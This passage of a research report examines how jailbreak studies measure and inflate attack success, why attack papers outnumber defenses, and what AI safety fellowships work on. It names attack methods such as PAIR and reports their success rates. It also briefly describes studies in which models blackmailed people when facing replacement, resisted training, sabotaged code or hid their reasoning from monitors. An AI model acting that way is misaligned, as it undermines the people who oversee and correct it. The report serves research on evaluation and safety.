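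The number of attempts can also affect which attack scores higher. In the first version of Nguyen and colleagues' experiment on Vicuna, repeated rewording scored 64% with up to 25 responses per request, while nested fiction scored 32% with one. When both were allowed at most five responses, nested fiction scored 66% and rewording 16%. This change also reduced rewording's starting points from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

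### Reporting the best of several configurations

Most attacks have settings, such as the wording of a template or the number of rounds of revision. Beyer and colleagues observe that papers usually report one setting, typically the one with the highest success rate. Selecting results this way can make a chance difference look like an improvement.

Suppose a new attack and an old one both have a true success rate of 80%. Researchers try five configurations of the new attack, each on 100 requests. Any one configuration has about a 13% chance of scoring 85 or higher by luck. The best of the five has about a 50% chance, and its score averages between 84 and 85. If the paper reports only that configuration and compares it with the old attack's expected 80%, it will show a false gain averaging nearly five points. This calculation assumes the five results are independent. If all five configurations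 are tested on the same requests, their scores tend to rise and fall together, and the inflation is usually smaller. Researchers can avoid the inflation by choosing the configuration on one set of requests and reporting its score on another.

An attack's success rate varies between configurations by much more than chance would explain. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), Maple, Kumar and Tapwal ran PAIR on 100 requests against the open model Mistral-7B, using three templates and one, two or three rounds of revision. The best of the nine combinations succeeded on 69% of requests, and the average was 39.7%. For an attack that teaches the model a made-up code, the best of 36 configurations succeeded on 81%, and the average was 15.9%. The researchers propose reporting the gap between best and average as (best − mean) / best, which is 0.425 for PAIR and 0.803 for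 the other attack.

These averages depend heavily on which configurations they include. An attacker who wanted PAIR to work would run more than one round, and with three rounds the average across templates was 59%. A low average can therefore result from including settings no attacker would choose. The gap is more informative when a paper explains why it tested those settings.

The best configuration's success rate can also understate the danger. Different PAIR templates broke different requests, and at three rounds at least one of the three templates succeeded on 88% of them. For the other attack, every request was broken by at least one of the 36 configurations. Maple and colleagues call the share of requests broken by at least one configuration "union coverage" and recommend it to defenders. Like any score based on many attempts, it tends to rise as attempts are added, because each extra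 configuration gives the attack another chance to succeed and the judge another chance to count a failure as a success.

### Attacks tested without the usual filters

Most attack papers test a model alone, without the filters that many commercial products add. Xin, Chen and colleagues measured the effect of these filters in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Findings of ACL, 2026). They assembled 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on matching topics, and ran ten attacks on seven models with six filters. Nearly every attack was detected by at least one filter.

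One of the six filters, PromptGuard, also flagged every harmless request, and a filter that blocks everything will catch every attack. The "at least one" result does not depend on PromptGuard, however. OpenAI's o3 model, used as a filter, let through fewer than 5% of attempts in most tests, at a cost of about a cent per conversation. It wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless requests, but these were meant to resemble harmful ones and would be rarer in ordinary use. Llama Guard wrongly flagged only 6%, but it missed 48% of PAIR's attempts against GPT-4o.

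Xin and colleagues conclude that earlier papers may have overestimated how well these attacks work in practice. That is fair for the attacks as published, but most of them were not adapted to these filters, and adaptive attacks might do better. The study is therefore better evidence about the scores in past papers than about the security of filtered systems.

### Automating the incremental part

AI agents are well suited to tasks with public starting code and an automatic score. *Claudini* (2026) concludes that agents can already automate incremental safety and security research. It considers attacks on models with visible internals especially suitable for automation, because strong methods already exist and every attempt returns a detailed numerical score.

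If agents can do this work, the number of small improvements to known attacks will depend less and less on how many people work on them. Faults in the scoring would also matter more, because an agent that tries hundreds of variants has hundreds of chances to find one that the judge scores higher even though the attack is no better.

### Reporting standards and reproduction

Proposals for better reporting agree on most points. Chouldechova and colleagues want authors to define the harmful behavior before they measure it, check that the requests ask for that behavior, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack. Nguyen and colleagues ask authors to report the threshold that counts as success, the number of responses allowed, and a baseline in which the unchanged request gets as many attempts as the attack. Beyer and colleagues recommend using full datasets and at least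 two judges, and checking about 100 responses by hand. Maple and colleagues would also have authors report the score of every configuration tested.

"Success" needs the most careful definition in systems where several AI agents work together. A September 2026 survey of their security, another *SoK*, found that 13 of 44 works computed an attack success rate, but for different units. An attack may corrupt a single message or an entire run, so the survey suggests naming the unit, as in "per-message" or "per-run" success rate.

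Xu and colleagues propose measuring more than the success rate, which by their count was the only measure of attacks in 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks and surveys. Their framework has seven measures for attacks, including how evenly an attack works across requests, how well it transfers to other models, and how many tokens and how much time it takes. One measure, borrowed from the study of market concentration, adds up the squares of each model's share of an attack's total success. An attack that works equally well on four models scores 0.25, and one that works on only one of them scores 1. This would distinguish a weakness shared by many models from one specific to a single product, which a single percentage cannot do. But more measures could also make it easier for authors to find one on which their attack ranks first, unless they say in advance which one matters.

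Most of these standards take the author time and mainly benefit later researchers. Beyer and colleagues describe how a team saves money by testing on its own small selection of requests, but later teams must then rerun every older attack on the same selection to compare fairly. Researchers have had common benchmarks since 2024 and still often build their own setups, so publishing another standard may change little if reviewers don't ask for it.

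Despite these faults, published attacks mostly work about as well as reported. *Jailbreak Foundry* rebuilt 30 attacks, 22 of them with help from the original code, and tested each under conditions as close as possible to those in its paper. The new success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. Individual results ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher, with a typical gap of 5.7 points. The uncertainty in rebuilding an attack is therefore as large as the gain in many incremental papers.

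The procedure also favored close matches, because the agents got another chance to fix a rebuilt attack when it scored more than ten points below its published score, but not when it scored too high. This second pass narrowed the average gap for six attacks from −16.2 to −7.6 points. Without it, the overall average would have been about 1.5 points below the published scores instead of slightly above them, which is still close.

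Reproducing a result under the original conditions can't reveal a poor judge or an unfair number of attempts, because the reproduction uses the same ones. It does show how much the result depends on details that papers leave out. For five of the attacks, the agents worked once from the paper alone and once from the paper and the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% reported in the papers. Most of the difference came from default settings, retries and output formats, not from the idea behind the attack.

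## How peer review and conferences reward attacks

A new attack helps a researcher's career most when a conference accepts the paper, so researchers have reason to write what reviewers favor. A common explanation for the large number of attack papers is that reviewers find a broken system more impressive than a slightly safer one. Zhang, of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, tested part of this idea by counting the attacks and defenses that the field's review articles cite.

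### What the review articles cite

Zhang took the bibliographies of 16 systematization papers, which are reviews that organize existing security research on a fairly mature topic, and classified each work by whether its main contribution was an attack or a defense. Zhang usually judged this from the work's title and the review's description of it. The analysis excludes surveys, benchmarks and works with no dominant side. After Zhang removed duplicates, 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers remained, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

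It is fairly certain that attacks outnumber defenses, but much less certain by how much. They do so in 12 of the 16 bibliographies according to Zhang's appendix, although the main text says 11. Counting duplicates, the bibliographies list 787 attacks and 563 defenses, a ratio of 1.40 to 1. One review, on attacks against models whose internals are hidden, contributes 172 of the attacks and only 5 of the defenses, and without it the ratio falls to 1.10. Another review, on methods that can prove no sufficiently small change to an input will fool a model (certified robustness), contributes 162 defenses and 19 attacks. Leaving out only that review raises the ratio to 1.92. As Zhang points out, the most attack-heavy reviews are each about a kind of attack, while defense-heavy ones tend to be about a kind of defense, so the overall ratio depends partly on which topics people chose to review.

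Zhang then counted attacks and defenses in a second set of surveys, on subjects from deepfakes to speech recognition. The text gives the number of surveys as 21, but the appendix lists 24. Zhang calculated a ratio for 15 of them, with a mean of 2.15 attacks per defense. Averaging the ratios exaggerates the lean toward attacks. If one survey cites four attacks per defense and another cites four defenses per attack, they lean equally in opposite directions, but their ratios (4 and 0.25) average 2.125. Adding up the papers in the 15 surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defenses, or 1.68 to 1. Including a sixteenth survey, which cites 14 attacks and 68 defenses but whose ratio is left blank in the appendix, lowers the pooled ratio to 1.45. These totals still count a paper twice if two surveys cite it.

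Four of the surveys are about language models, and together they cite 156 attacks and 86 defenses, or 1.81 to 1. Two of the four, both from 2026, cover jailbreak attacks and defenses. One cites 25 attacks and 31 defenses, and the other cites 41 attacks and 8 defenses. Their ratios differ by a factor of six despite the shared subject, so the ratio depends heavily on what each survey's authors looked for.

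### Security conferences and machine-learning conferences

Among the works that the 16 reviews cite, the ratio of attacks to defenses is higher in security conferences and journals (189 to 90, or 2.10 to 1) than in AI conferences and journals (332 to 297, or 1.12 to 1).

| Field | Conference | Attacks per defense |
|---|---|---|
| Security | USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| Security | IEEE S&P | 3.00 |
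| Security | NDSS | 2.33 |
| Security | ACM CCS | 1.95 |
| Machine learning and general AI | ICLR | 0.95 |
| Machine learning and general AI | ICML | 0.84 |
| Machine learning and general AI | NeurIPS | 0.82 |
| Machine learning and general AI | AAAI | 0.71 |
| Computer vision | CVPR | 4.64 |
| Computer vision | ICCV | 10.00 |
| Computer vision | ECCV | 17.00 |

All four security conferences publish more attack papers than defense papers, so Zhang attributes the imbalance to a norm in security research rather than to the habits of any one program committee. The imbalance is larger at the vision conferences, which Zhang thinks reflects the long influence of adversarial examples, where new attacks set the standard and few defenses lasted. The most extreme attack-to-defense ratios at vision conferences are probably based on a handful of defense papers.

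Papers on defenses slightly outnumber papers on attacks at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which publish much of the research on language-model safety. If reviewers' preference for attacks were a main cause of the jailbreak literature, we would expect the opposite. Security conferences do publish more papers on attacks, but they published few papers on language models in 2023 and 2024, when the number of jailbreak papers was already climbing.

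A count of published papers can't rule out that machine-learning reviewers favor attacks, because it depends on both what researchers submit and what reviewers accept. Suppose a conference receives 300 attack papers and accepts 90, and receives 500 defense papers and accepts 100. It publishes 0.9 attack papers per defense paper, but it accepts 30% of attack submissions and only 20% of defense submissions. Measuring reviewers' preferences would require acceptance rates for each type, which Zhang doesn't have.

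The slight lean toward defenses may also come from the choice of reviews. Work on certified robustness is mathematical and mostly appears at machine-learning conferences, so the one review that covers it could account for as much as half of the 297 defenses from AI venues. Without that review, the papers counted from those venues might well lean toward attacks too.

Counting citations has other limits, some of which Zhang acknowledges. The reviews reflect their authors' view of the field rather than everything it produced, and those authors were all writing for security conferences. Recent work is underrepresented because a review takes years to research and publish. Attacks pulled ahead of defenses around 2016, and the gap was widest in 2021. It appears to narrow after 2022, but Zhang attributes this to the delay. Only two of the 16 reviews focus on language models. The study is therefore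 good evidence that AI security leaned toward attacks before ChatGPT, but weak evidence about jailbreak papers.

### Why one success is enough for an attack

Zhang attributes the imbalance mainly to the different standards that attacks and defenses have to meet. One example is enough to prove an attack paper's claim that something can fail, and to refute a defense paper's claim, made at least implicitly, that something won't.

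A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose a new attack has a 30% chance of working on each of five models. The chance that it works on at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Now suppose a new defense has a 90% chance of withstanding each of twelve known attacks. The chance that it withstands all of them is 0.9¹², or 28%. The mediocre attack is therefore about three times as likely as the good defense to produce a publishable result. To reach 83%, the defense would need about a 98.5% chance of withstanding each attack.

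Both calculations assume independent outcomes, which is seldom true. Models share weaknesses, so an attack that fails on one is more likely to fail on the next. If an attack always succeeded on all five models or on none, the attacker's chance would be just 30%. Attacks also resemble one another, and if all twelve succeeded or failed together, the defense's chance would be 90%. Real cases lie between full independence and these extremes, so the gap between the attacker's chance and the defense's is usually smaller than 83% against 28%. But reviewers also expect defense papers to test against adaptive attacks, which are harder to withstand than known ones. Adding one adaptive attack with a 50% chance of success would halve the defense's chance from 28% to 14%.

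The gap also depends on how many models reviewers require an attack to work on. Requiring at least two of the five lowers the attack's chance from 83% to 47%, and requiring at least three lowers it to 16%, below the defense's 28%. Much of the attack's advantage therefore comes from a convention about how much evidence is enough, which conferences could change.

It is also easier for an attack to count as new than for a defense. Zhang lists several ways to be novel, including a new method, a known method applied to a new target, and an untested threat model. After the GPT models were released, for example, there were many more papers on membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. According to one of the 16 reviews, many of these papers relied on weak evaluations. Reviewers give a defense less credit for being tested on one more model,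 because they want to know whether it withstands an attacker who has studied it.

An attack paper is also easier to present. People trusted a system, one of its assumptions turned out to be false, and the paper shows how. A defense paper's claim is more fragile, because the next attack may overturn it. Zhang suggests that attacks keep their prestige even after they stop working because researchers treat them as discoveries about how systems behave, but see defenses as temporary repairs. A defense can also cause other problems, such as making a model more robust but less private, and the paper has to show that it doesn't. In jailbreak research, an attack paper can report just a success rate, but a defense paper also has to report how many harmless requests the defense blocks.

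Attacks can also require fewer resources than defenses. In Zhang's clearest example, a university group can extract a neural network from a chip with fairly accessible laboratory equipment, by measuring physical signals that the chip gives off. Preventing this may require redesigning the chip, which such a group can rarely do. Similarly, an outsider can attack a commercial language model through a chat window but can't retrain it.

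These explanations are plausible, and the arithmetic behind the difference in standards is hard to dispute, but nobody has tested the explanations on reviewers. Researchers could do so directly by giving reviewers attack and defense papers of equal quality and comparing the scores. Zhang infers the incentives from the published literature and remarks in the reviews.

The stricter standard for defenses is also partly justified. If reviewers wrongly accept a defense, a company may rely on it and leave its users exposed, whereas a wrongly accepted attack wastes some of other researchers' time. This is a good reason to keep testing defenses hard, but not to accept attacks on so little evidence.

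### Racing to publish first

Researchers in every field compete to publish first, and economists have measured how this affects the quality of their work. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared database that includes objective measures of each structure's quality. In the paper's model, a scientist who spends longer on a project improves it but runs a greater risk that a rival will publish first. The most promising projects attract the most rivals, so scientists rush those projects the most.

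The data fit the model. The pair measured each structure's promise by how many citations they predicted it would attract. Compared with structures at the 10th percentile of promise, those at the 90th were 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race, took over two months less to complete, and scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality. Promising proteins might be harder to work on, so the pair also looked at publicly funded groups whose mission is to cover a wide variety of proteins and who publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. For these groups, quality fell less as promise rose, which suggests that racing causes at least part of the decline.

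Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment. They told some of 309 structural biologists that a rival was very probably working on the same project, and told the rest that this was unlikely. The first group planned to finish in 11 months on average, compared with 17 for the second, and planned slightly fewer quality checks. When Hill and Stein extended the survey to nine other fields, which did not include computer science, for a total of 8,237 responses, researchers in most of those fields reacted similarly.

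Losing a race to publish first reduces a paper's citations less than scientists expect. In a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found that the losing paper receives 21% fewer citations than it otherwise would, and 44% of the citations that the two papers receive together. The structural biologists they surveyed had expected a loss of 59%. After a lost race, newcomers' later work received 34% fewer citations, compared with 16% fewer for veterans.

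*Race to the Bottom* says another field would show the same pattern only if researchers agree on which projects are promising, losing a race carries a real penalty, and less time means lower quality. Jailbreak research probably meets the first condition, because the release of a major model gives everyone the same obvious target on the same day. It probably also meets the third, because a few more weeks would allow a larger set of requests, a second judge and some checking by hand. The size of the penalty for losing is unknown. Structural biologists rarely share results before publication, but machine-learning researchers can post a preprint as soon as it is ready, so a race in jailbreak research may be shorter and the loser may find out sooner.

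Rushed work also does less damage when it is easy to redo. Hill and Stein estimate that replicating a protein structure costs about $120,000, and that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion improving rushed ones. Since AI agents can rebuild a published jailbreak in about half an hour, racing to publish probably wastes much less per paper in jailbreak research than in structural biology.

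Losing the race to publish can improve a paper. Some of the biologists in the companion study were still working when they learned that a rival had published. They took longer to finish than teams who lost at the last moment, and they tended to add structures and more analysis of what the protein does. A jailbreak team in that position could likewise investigate why its attack works, but it would be faster to change one component and report a gain of a few points.

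### Counting papers

Competition can lower standards even if nobody rushes or cheats. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. Journals accept every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. Each laboratory has a power W, the chance that it detects a true effect, and an effort e between 1 and 100. Its rate of false positives is

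α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e),

and its chance of starting a study at each step is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e, so careful laboratories make fewer mistakes but work more slowly.

Two laboratories both have a power of 0.8, but one has an effort of 75 and the other an effort of 1. The first has a false-positive rate of 5% and starts a study in about 62% of steps. It publishes about 0.08 new results per step, and 36% of them are false. The second has a false-positive rate of 67% and starts a study at every step. It publishes 0.68 results per step, nearly nine times as many, and 88% of them are false.

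In the simulation, laboratories with more publications are more likely to produce new laboratories, which copy their methods with small random changes. Over the generations, effort declines until it is close to the minimum. Replication slowed this decline but did not stop it, even when half of all studies were replications and a laboratory whose result failed to replicate lost a hundred times what a new result earned. An independent team rebuilt the simulation from its written description. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reported one coding error, which had hidden a period when laboratories turned almost entirely to careless replications. The original conclusions survived the correction.

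A researcher who tries a new attack and finds that it doesn't beat the old one has little to publish, so the literature consists mostly of successes. Small samples, a lenient judge and a choice among several configurations all make a success easier to obtain. If students learn these habits from groups that publish a lot, the habits will spread without anyone intending it.

In other respects the model fits less well. Published jailbreaks mostly work when others rerun them, and the doubtful claims are usually the small gains over earlier attacks. The model also assumes that a scientist's career depends on the number of papers they publish. Smaldino and McElreath support this with evidence from biology and anecdotes about hiring committees, not with data on machine learning. Finally, the model covers how researchers work, not which topics they choose, so it can explain why attack papers are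 careless but not why researchers write attacks instead of defenses. Explaining that choice requires assuming that attack papers are quicker to write or easier to publish, as Zhang argues.

### Two replies

One reply to Zhang is that a young field should produce more attacks than defenses. Researchers can't protect a system until they know how it fails, and a defense built too early may guard against the wrong threat. Attack research can also show that a threat is weaker than people believed. Zhang accepts this argument for new areas but not for adversarial examples or membership inference, which researchers have studied for years. Zhang adds that the gap between attacks and defenses widened as the field matured, whereas a temporary gap should have narrowed.

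The reply is stronger for language models than for the older subjects, because they keep changing and can fail in new ways. But the reply only justifies attack papers that document something new, so someone who fully accepts it can still object to incremental work.

The other reply is that companies develop many defenses without publishing them, since they have good reason to keep their protections secret. Outside researchers who break those protections have good reason to publish. One review in Zhang's set covered the theft of models that run on phones and other devices. For several types of theft, its authors were "not aware of industry defense solutions", which may mean either that none exist or that nobody has described them in public. Either way, a count of papers overstates the imbalance in effort. Zhang replies that outsiders can't check or build on a secret defense. That is true,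 but the complaint is then that too little defense work is public, rather than that too little is done.

A related objection is that too few defenses are deployed. Many published defenses slow a system down, cost too much or make it less useful, and more papers of the same kind wouldn't change that. Zhang largely agrees and widens the proposal to include deployment engineering, benchmark maintenance, and fixes based on red-teaming results.

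### What might change the incentives

Zhang does not propose specific remedies, but the difference in standards suggests two. Reviewers could require more of attack papers, such as success on several models or an explanation of why the attack works. Rando's post proposes similar criteria. Reviewers could also accept defense papers that make limited claims, such as that a method withstands a stated class of attacker with a stated loss of performance on harmless requests. Work on certified robustness already makes limited claims of this kind, with proofs that hold only for input changes up to a certain size. However, requiring success on several models would count against a paper that exposes a serious flaw in one widely used product.

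Hill and Stein note that, to reduce the pressure to publish first, some journals in other sciences now offer a grace period during which they will still consider a paper after a rival has published the same result. In jailbreak research, this would help a team that wanted another month to check the judge it uses to score attacks. It would also let more near-duplicates through, so it better suits a field where people worry more about the quality of papers than the number.

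Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) argue in *Open science and modified funding lotteries* that funders can also slow the decline in methods by using a modified lottery, which draws at random among proposals that meet a standard of rigor. A long list of publications then brings no further advantage. The lottery would affect jailbreak papers less than most science, because many of them need hardly any funding.

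The most visible recent measure is arXiv's cap on submissions. On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter, in every subject, to two papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) presents the rule as a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI tools. In September, arXiv had received 40,363 submissions, almost twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated nearly 9,000 support tickets. The chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, quoted in 404 Media (Gault, 2026), blames a fairly small share of authors for many of the low-quality papers. arXiv has also seen more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more studies split into several articles.

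Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, but October has an extra day, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. One month of figures can't show whether the limit worked, because submissions might have grown faster without it. The limit is easy to get around because it applies only to the person who submits a paper. Co-authors can take turns submitting, as the science blogger telescoper (2026) noticed the day after the limit took effect.

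The limit also slows down people who produce good work quickly. Rejected submissions count toward it, and Avasthi (2026) objects that the pace of publication now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have rather than on how much science people do. She accepts that the moderators are under real pressure, since submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years.

The submission limit is poorly suited to reducing incremental attack papers. It restrains a few people who submit a great deal, but most authors in safety and ethics research appear on only one conference paper. A newcomer who writes one jailbreak paper during a three-month placement will never come near two submissions a month. The limit also doesn't distinguish a new vulnerability from a small variation on an old one, and it has no effect on what conference reviewers accept. An earlier arXiv rule may even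 have made the problem worse. Since late 2025, arXiv has required review articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review before it accepts them. Researchers use these formats to summarize a crowded literature or criticize its priorities, while a paper that reports a five-point gain doesn't have to meet that requirement.

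## How fellowships and hiring shape what newcomers work on

Many newcomers do their first AI safety research in a fellowship, a funded placement of a few months under a mentor. Two well-known programs list few attacks among their projects, even though short placements might be expected to favor attack papers because a new attack can be finished in three months and many other projects can't. One of the programs also does far more work on misalignment than the big conferences publish.

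### From a course to a job

A typical route goes from an introductory course and a technical bootcamp to a part-time research program, then a full-time fellowship, and then a job, though few people take every step. MATS, the fellowship that appears most often in the conference tracker, advises people who want a stronger application to try the bootcamp ARENA or the part-time program SPAR first.

SPAR requires the least of its participants. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, they work remotely for three months on a project a professional has proposed, and the program ends with a Demo Day that safety organizations attend. For spring 2026, SPAR accepted applications from undergraduates and professionals, did not require research experience, and typically expected 5 to 20 hours of work a week.

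MATS is much harder to get into. It accepts about 4% of people who start an application and 7% of those who finish every stage. In summer 2022 it accepted 33%. MATS planned for 120 fellows in summer 2026, its largest cohort so far, which would mean 1,700 to 3,000 applicants at the current rates. Fellows work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks. Mentors choose people who seem able to learn quickly and do strong research, and MATS lists publications, blog posts and open-source projects as ways to show this. Applicants therefore have a reason to publish something, though it needn't be a conference paper.

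Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months, and fellows aim to produce a public output such as a paper. Anthropic tells applicants that they don't need a PhD, machine learning experience or published papers. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Anthropic reports that over 65% of fellows have published work from the program and that over 35% of those in past cohorts joined the company full-time. It doesn't report how many of the fellows it hired had published, so readers can't tell from these percentages whether publishing helps fellows get hired.

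In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek (2026) reviewed about three years of writing on hiring in the field. She expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships in 2026, even though many of the programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. She thinks the field lacks senior researchers who can supervise them, and says there is little information on how many fellows stay. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but she suspects that shorter and remote programs do worse.

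The shortage of supervisors affects what employers look for. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many of them could hire only people who need little supervision, and a bad hire would take up a senior researcher's time. They put the most trust in having worked with a candidate, or in a recommendation from a colleague whose judgment they knew, and gave publications less weight. A paper probably helps most when someone is applying for a first fellowship and nobody in the field has worked with them yet.

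### Why a short placement might favor attacks

Nobody has measured whether short placements lead to more attack papers. The case that they do is inferred from how the programs work, starting with their length. In autumn 2026 the MATS program ran for ten weeks, from September 28 to December 4. In one large MATS stream, researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations pitch dozens of projects. Fellows spend about a week trying some out and are assigned projects from the second week. On that schedule, a ten-week program leaves about eight weeks for research. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at a symposium at the end.

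An attack project fits this schedule well because the target is clear from the first day, the older attacks come with code, and researchers can score each new variant within hours. Researchers who study misalignment often have to create the behavior before they can test anything. According to MATS (2025), one fellow spent the summer 2025 program trying to build a realistic setting in which a coding agent could sabotage software. Three others trained models to resist further training by deliberately not exploring, in order to study how to detect this resistance.

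Setup time can matter a lot in a short fellowship. Suppose a fellow has eight weeks and can test one idea a week, each with a 25% chance of producing a publishable result. If testing can start immediately, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%. If building a test setting takes the first six weeks, the fellow can test only two ideas, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.75², or 44%. Six more months would raise both above 99%. The numbers are invented, and real ideas don't succeed or fail independently, but a cautious fellow facing similar odds would choose the attack, because testing it can start immediately.

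This head start may be shrinking. Kai Fronsdal, a MATS fellow in the same cohort, presented Petri, an AI agent that looks for misaligned behavior in other models. It lets researchers test a hypothesis in 10 to 20 minutes instead of spending weeks on a custom test environment. With tools like this, a fellow who wants to study misalignment can get results in the first week too.

Low cost is probably less of a reason to choose a jailbreak project inside a funded fellowship than outside one. MATS (2026) gave its autumn fellows $8,000 a month for compute and a stipend of $5,000 a month, and Anthropic's fellows get about $15,000 a month for compute. A few hundred jailbreak attempts with an attack like PAIR would use very little of either compute budget.

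Hiring may also encourage newcomers to do incremental work. Most of the demand Teichman found in technical research was for what MATS calls Iterators, people who can quickly run experiments on an established research agenda. Improving a known attack is good evidence of that skill, and it can also earn company bounties and prizes. But a quick, competent study of a model's internals is equally good evidence, so a preference for Iterators favors incremental work in general rather than attacks in particular.

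That preference may not last. Most of the technical organizations Teichman interviewed expect that within two years they will value people who create new lines of research more highly, because AI will handle more of the routine experiments. *Claudini*, by Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, showed that AI already does this in attack research. Its first author was a MATS fellow.

One weakness in the inference is that newcomers often don't choose their projects alone. Mentors pitch most of the ideas at Anthropic and in the large MATS stream, and SPAR's mentors write the project descriptions before anyone applies. Some MATS mentors assign the direction, while others let fellows propose their own. Mentors who already have a job and a reputation don't need a paper by December. If mentors mostly care about misalignment, their fellows will mostly work on it, even if an attack would make a convenient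 project.

What a mentor wants can differ from what helps a fellow's career. A fellow who spends three months thinking about a difficult question may learn a lot but have nothing to show the next employer. At least one MATS mentor has responded by choosing fellows who seemed happy to spend the whole placement thinking and under little pressure to produce something visible.

### Counting attacks in the project lists

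Public lists of projects offer a partial test. Below, a project counts as an attack project if its description presents a new way to attack an AI system as the main output, regardless of who is meant to use it. This excludes projects that mainly build a defense, a benchmark or an evaluation, and projects in which an AI attacks other software.

By this rule, 4 of the 137 projects (2.9%) that SPAR listed for spring 2026 are attack projects. One tries to work out what a model is writing from the power use, radio signals or sound of the chips it runs on. Another builds a framework in which AI agents coordinate different attacks on other agents. A third plants manipulations in the long-term memory of a group of agents, where they take effect later. Only the fourth explicitly mentions jailbreaks, which are intended for auditing. Its mentors expect that people will one day have to check AI systems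 more capable than themselves, and hope that attacks on the models' underlying architecture will make this possible.

None of the four descriptions includes a plan to beat an older jailbreak's success rate on a standard set of requests. The projects don't start out as incremental work, but they may become incremental because a plan can shrink a good deal in three months.

Four other projects are borderline. Two stress-test methods for training models to behave well, one examines whether models can hide their thoughts from tools that read their internal activity, and one trains an "investigator" model to find strange behavior in another model. Including them would raise the total to 8 of the 137 projects, or 5.8%. Roughly 50 of the 137 are on policy, strategy, biology or other subjects where a new attack on a model would be out of place. If those are excluded instead, the original four make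 up about 5% of the remainder. At least five projects are defenses against attack or misuse, including one that looks for harmful requests split across several sessions and one that tries to prove mathematically that a safety filter works.

MATS's lists have even less on jailbreaks. It published abstracts for 71 posters from summer 2025, and none presents a new jailbreak. One poster clearly meets the counting rule. It studies how models built from many specialized parts leak information through a chip's power use and electromagnetic signals. A second, on a public red-teaming competition with $20,000 in prizes, meets the rule if the contestants' attacks count as the project's output. A third used language models to match AI researchers' accounts across websites, which attacks people's privacy rather than an AI system. All three together would make up only 4% of the posters.

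In winter 2026, 87 MATS fellows produced 54 posters, which MATS (2026) sorted into six categories: interpretability (17), oversight and control (13), governance and strategy (8), agency (6), evaluations (6) and security (4). The four security posters cover an AI agent that entered hacking competitions, a way to audit AI systems without revealing private data, a platform for research on the security of groups of agents, and a warning that training on useful tasks may also teach dangerous skills. None of the four has a new attack on a model as its main output. MATS's summary describes only some of the posters in the other categories, so a full count isn't possible, but none of those it describes is a new jailbreak.

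These shares are far below those at the conferences, where 19.3% of safety papers were on red-teaming and 21.4% designed an attack. The comparison is rough, because the 21.4% isn't limited to attack papers and the project lists include policy work that would never go to a machine-learning conference. Project descriptions also don't show which projects become papers. Attacks make up 2.9% of SPAR's projects. If all four attack projects led to papers and only a third of the other 133 did, attacks would make up 8% of the papers, which is still well under half the conference share.

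For oversight and control, the difference is just as large in the other direction. They were the subject of 21 of the 71 MATS posters from summer 2025 (30%) and 24% of those from winter 2026. At the ten conferences, control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk together made up 1.3% of safety papers. MATS's category is broader, since it includes ways to supervise models during training, and much of the research on control doesn't appear at conferences. But the gap is too wide for definitions alone to explain. At least at MATS, newcomers seem to devote a larger share of their work to the topics that attack papers are said to crowd out than researchers at the conferences do.

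Anthropic's fellows have also produced influential work unrelated to jailbreaks. One group discovered subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. A model trained on number sequences generated by a model that preferred owls came to prefer owls too. Misalignment spread in the same way, even after strict filtering of the data, but only between models with the same starting point. Another group placed 16 models in simulated companies where they faced replacement or a conflict of goals, and models from several developers took harmful actions such as blackmail. Anthropic also lists Petri among its fellows' work, so two programs list it.

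The Anthropic program's main example of jailbreak work is a defense. A fellow developed a method that blocks whole classes of dangerous jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of examples, and Anthropic made it a key part of the safeguards on its more capable models. The method needs those examples, so it depends on people continuing to find new attacks.

Fellowships could be responsible for some of the jailbreak literature, since fellows do write attack papers such as *Claudini*, but they are unlikely to be responsible for most of it. The conference tracker found 48 papers, across all topics, with MATS as the lead safety organization. Even if all 48 were on red-teaming or adversarial robustness, they would make up only 8% of the 584 papers it lists on those two topics. The count of 48 is a lower bound, but the tracker would have to miss most of MATS's papers for this conclusion to change.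 SPAR and MATS also choose mentors for their interest in the risks of advanced AI. A student whose supervisor works on computer security may face quite different incentives, and no comparable list exists for university groups.

### Do the programs change what people do?

The lists show what fellows work on but not what they would have worked on otherwise. A 2026 audit of 17 talent programs, including MATS, SPAR and Anthropic's, found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. Programs that discuss their own effect rely on asking participants, who can only guess what they would have done without the program.

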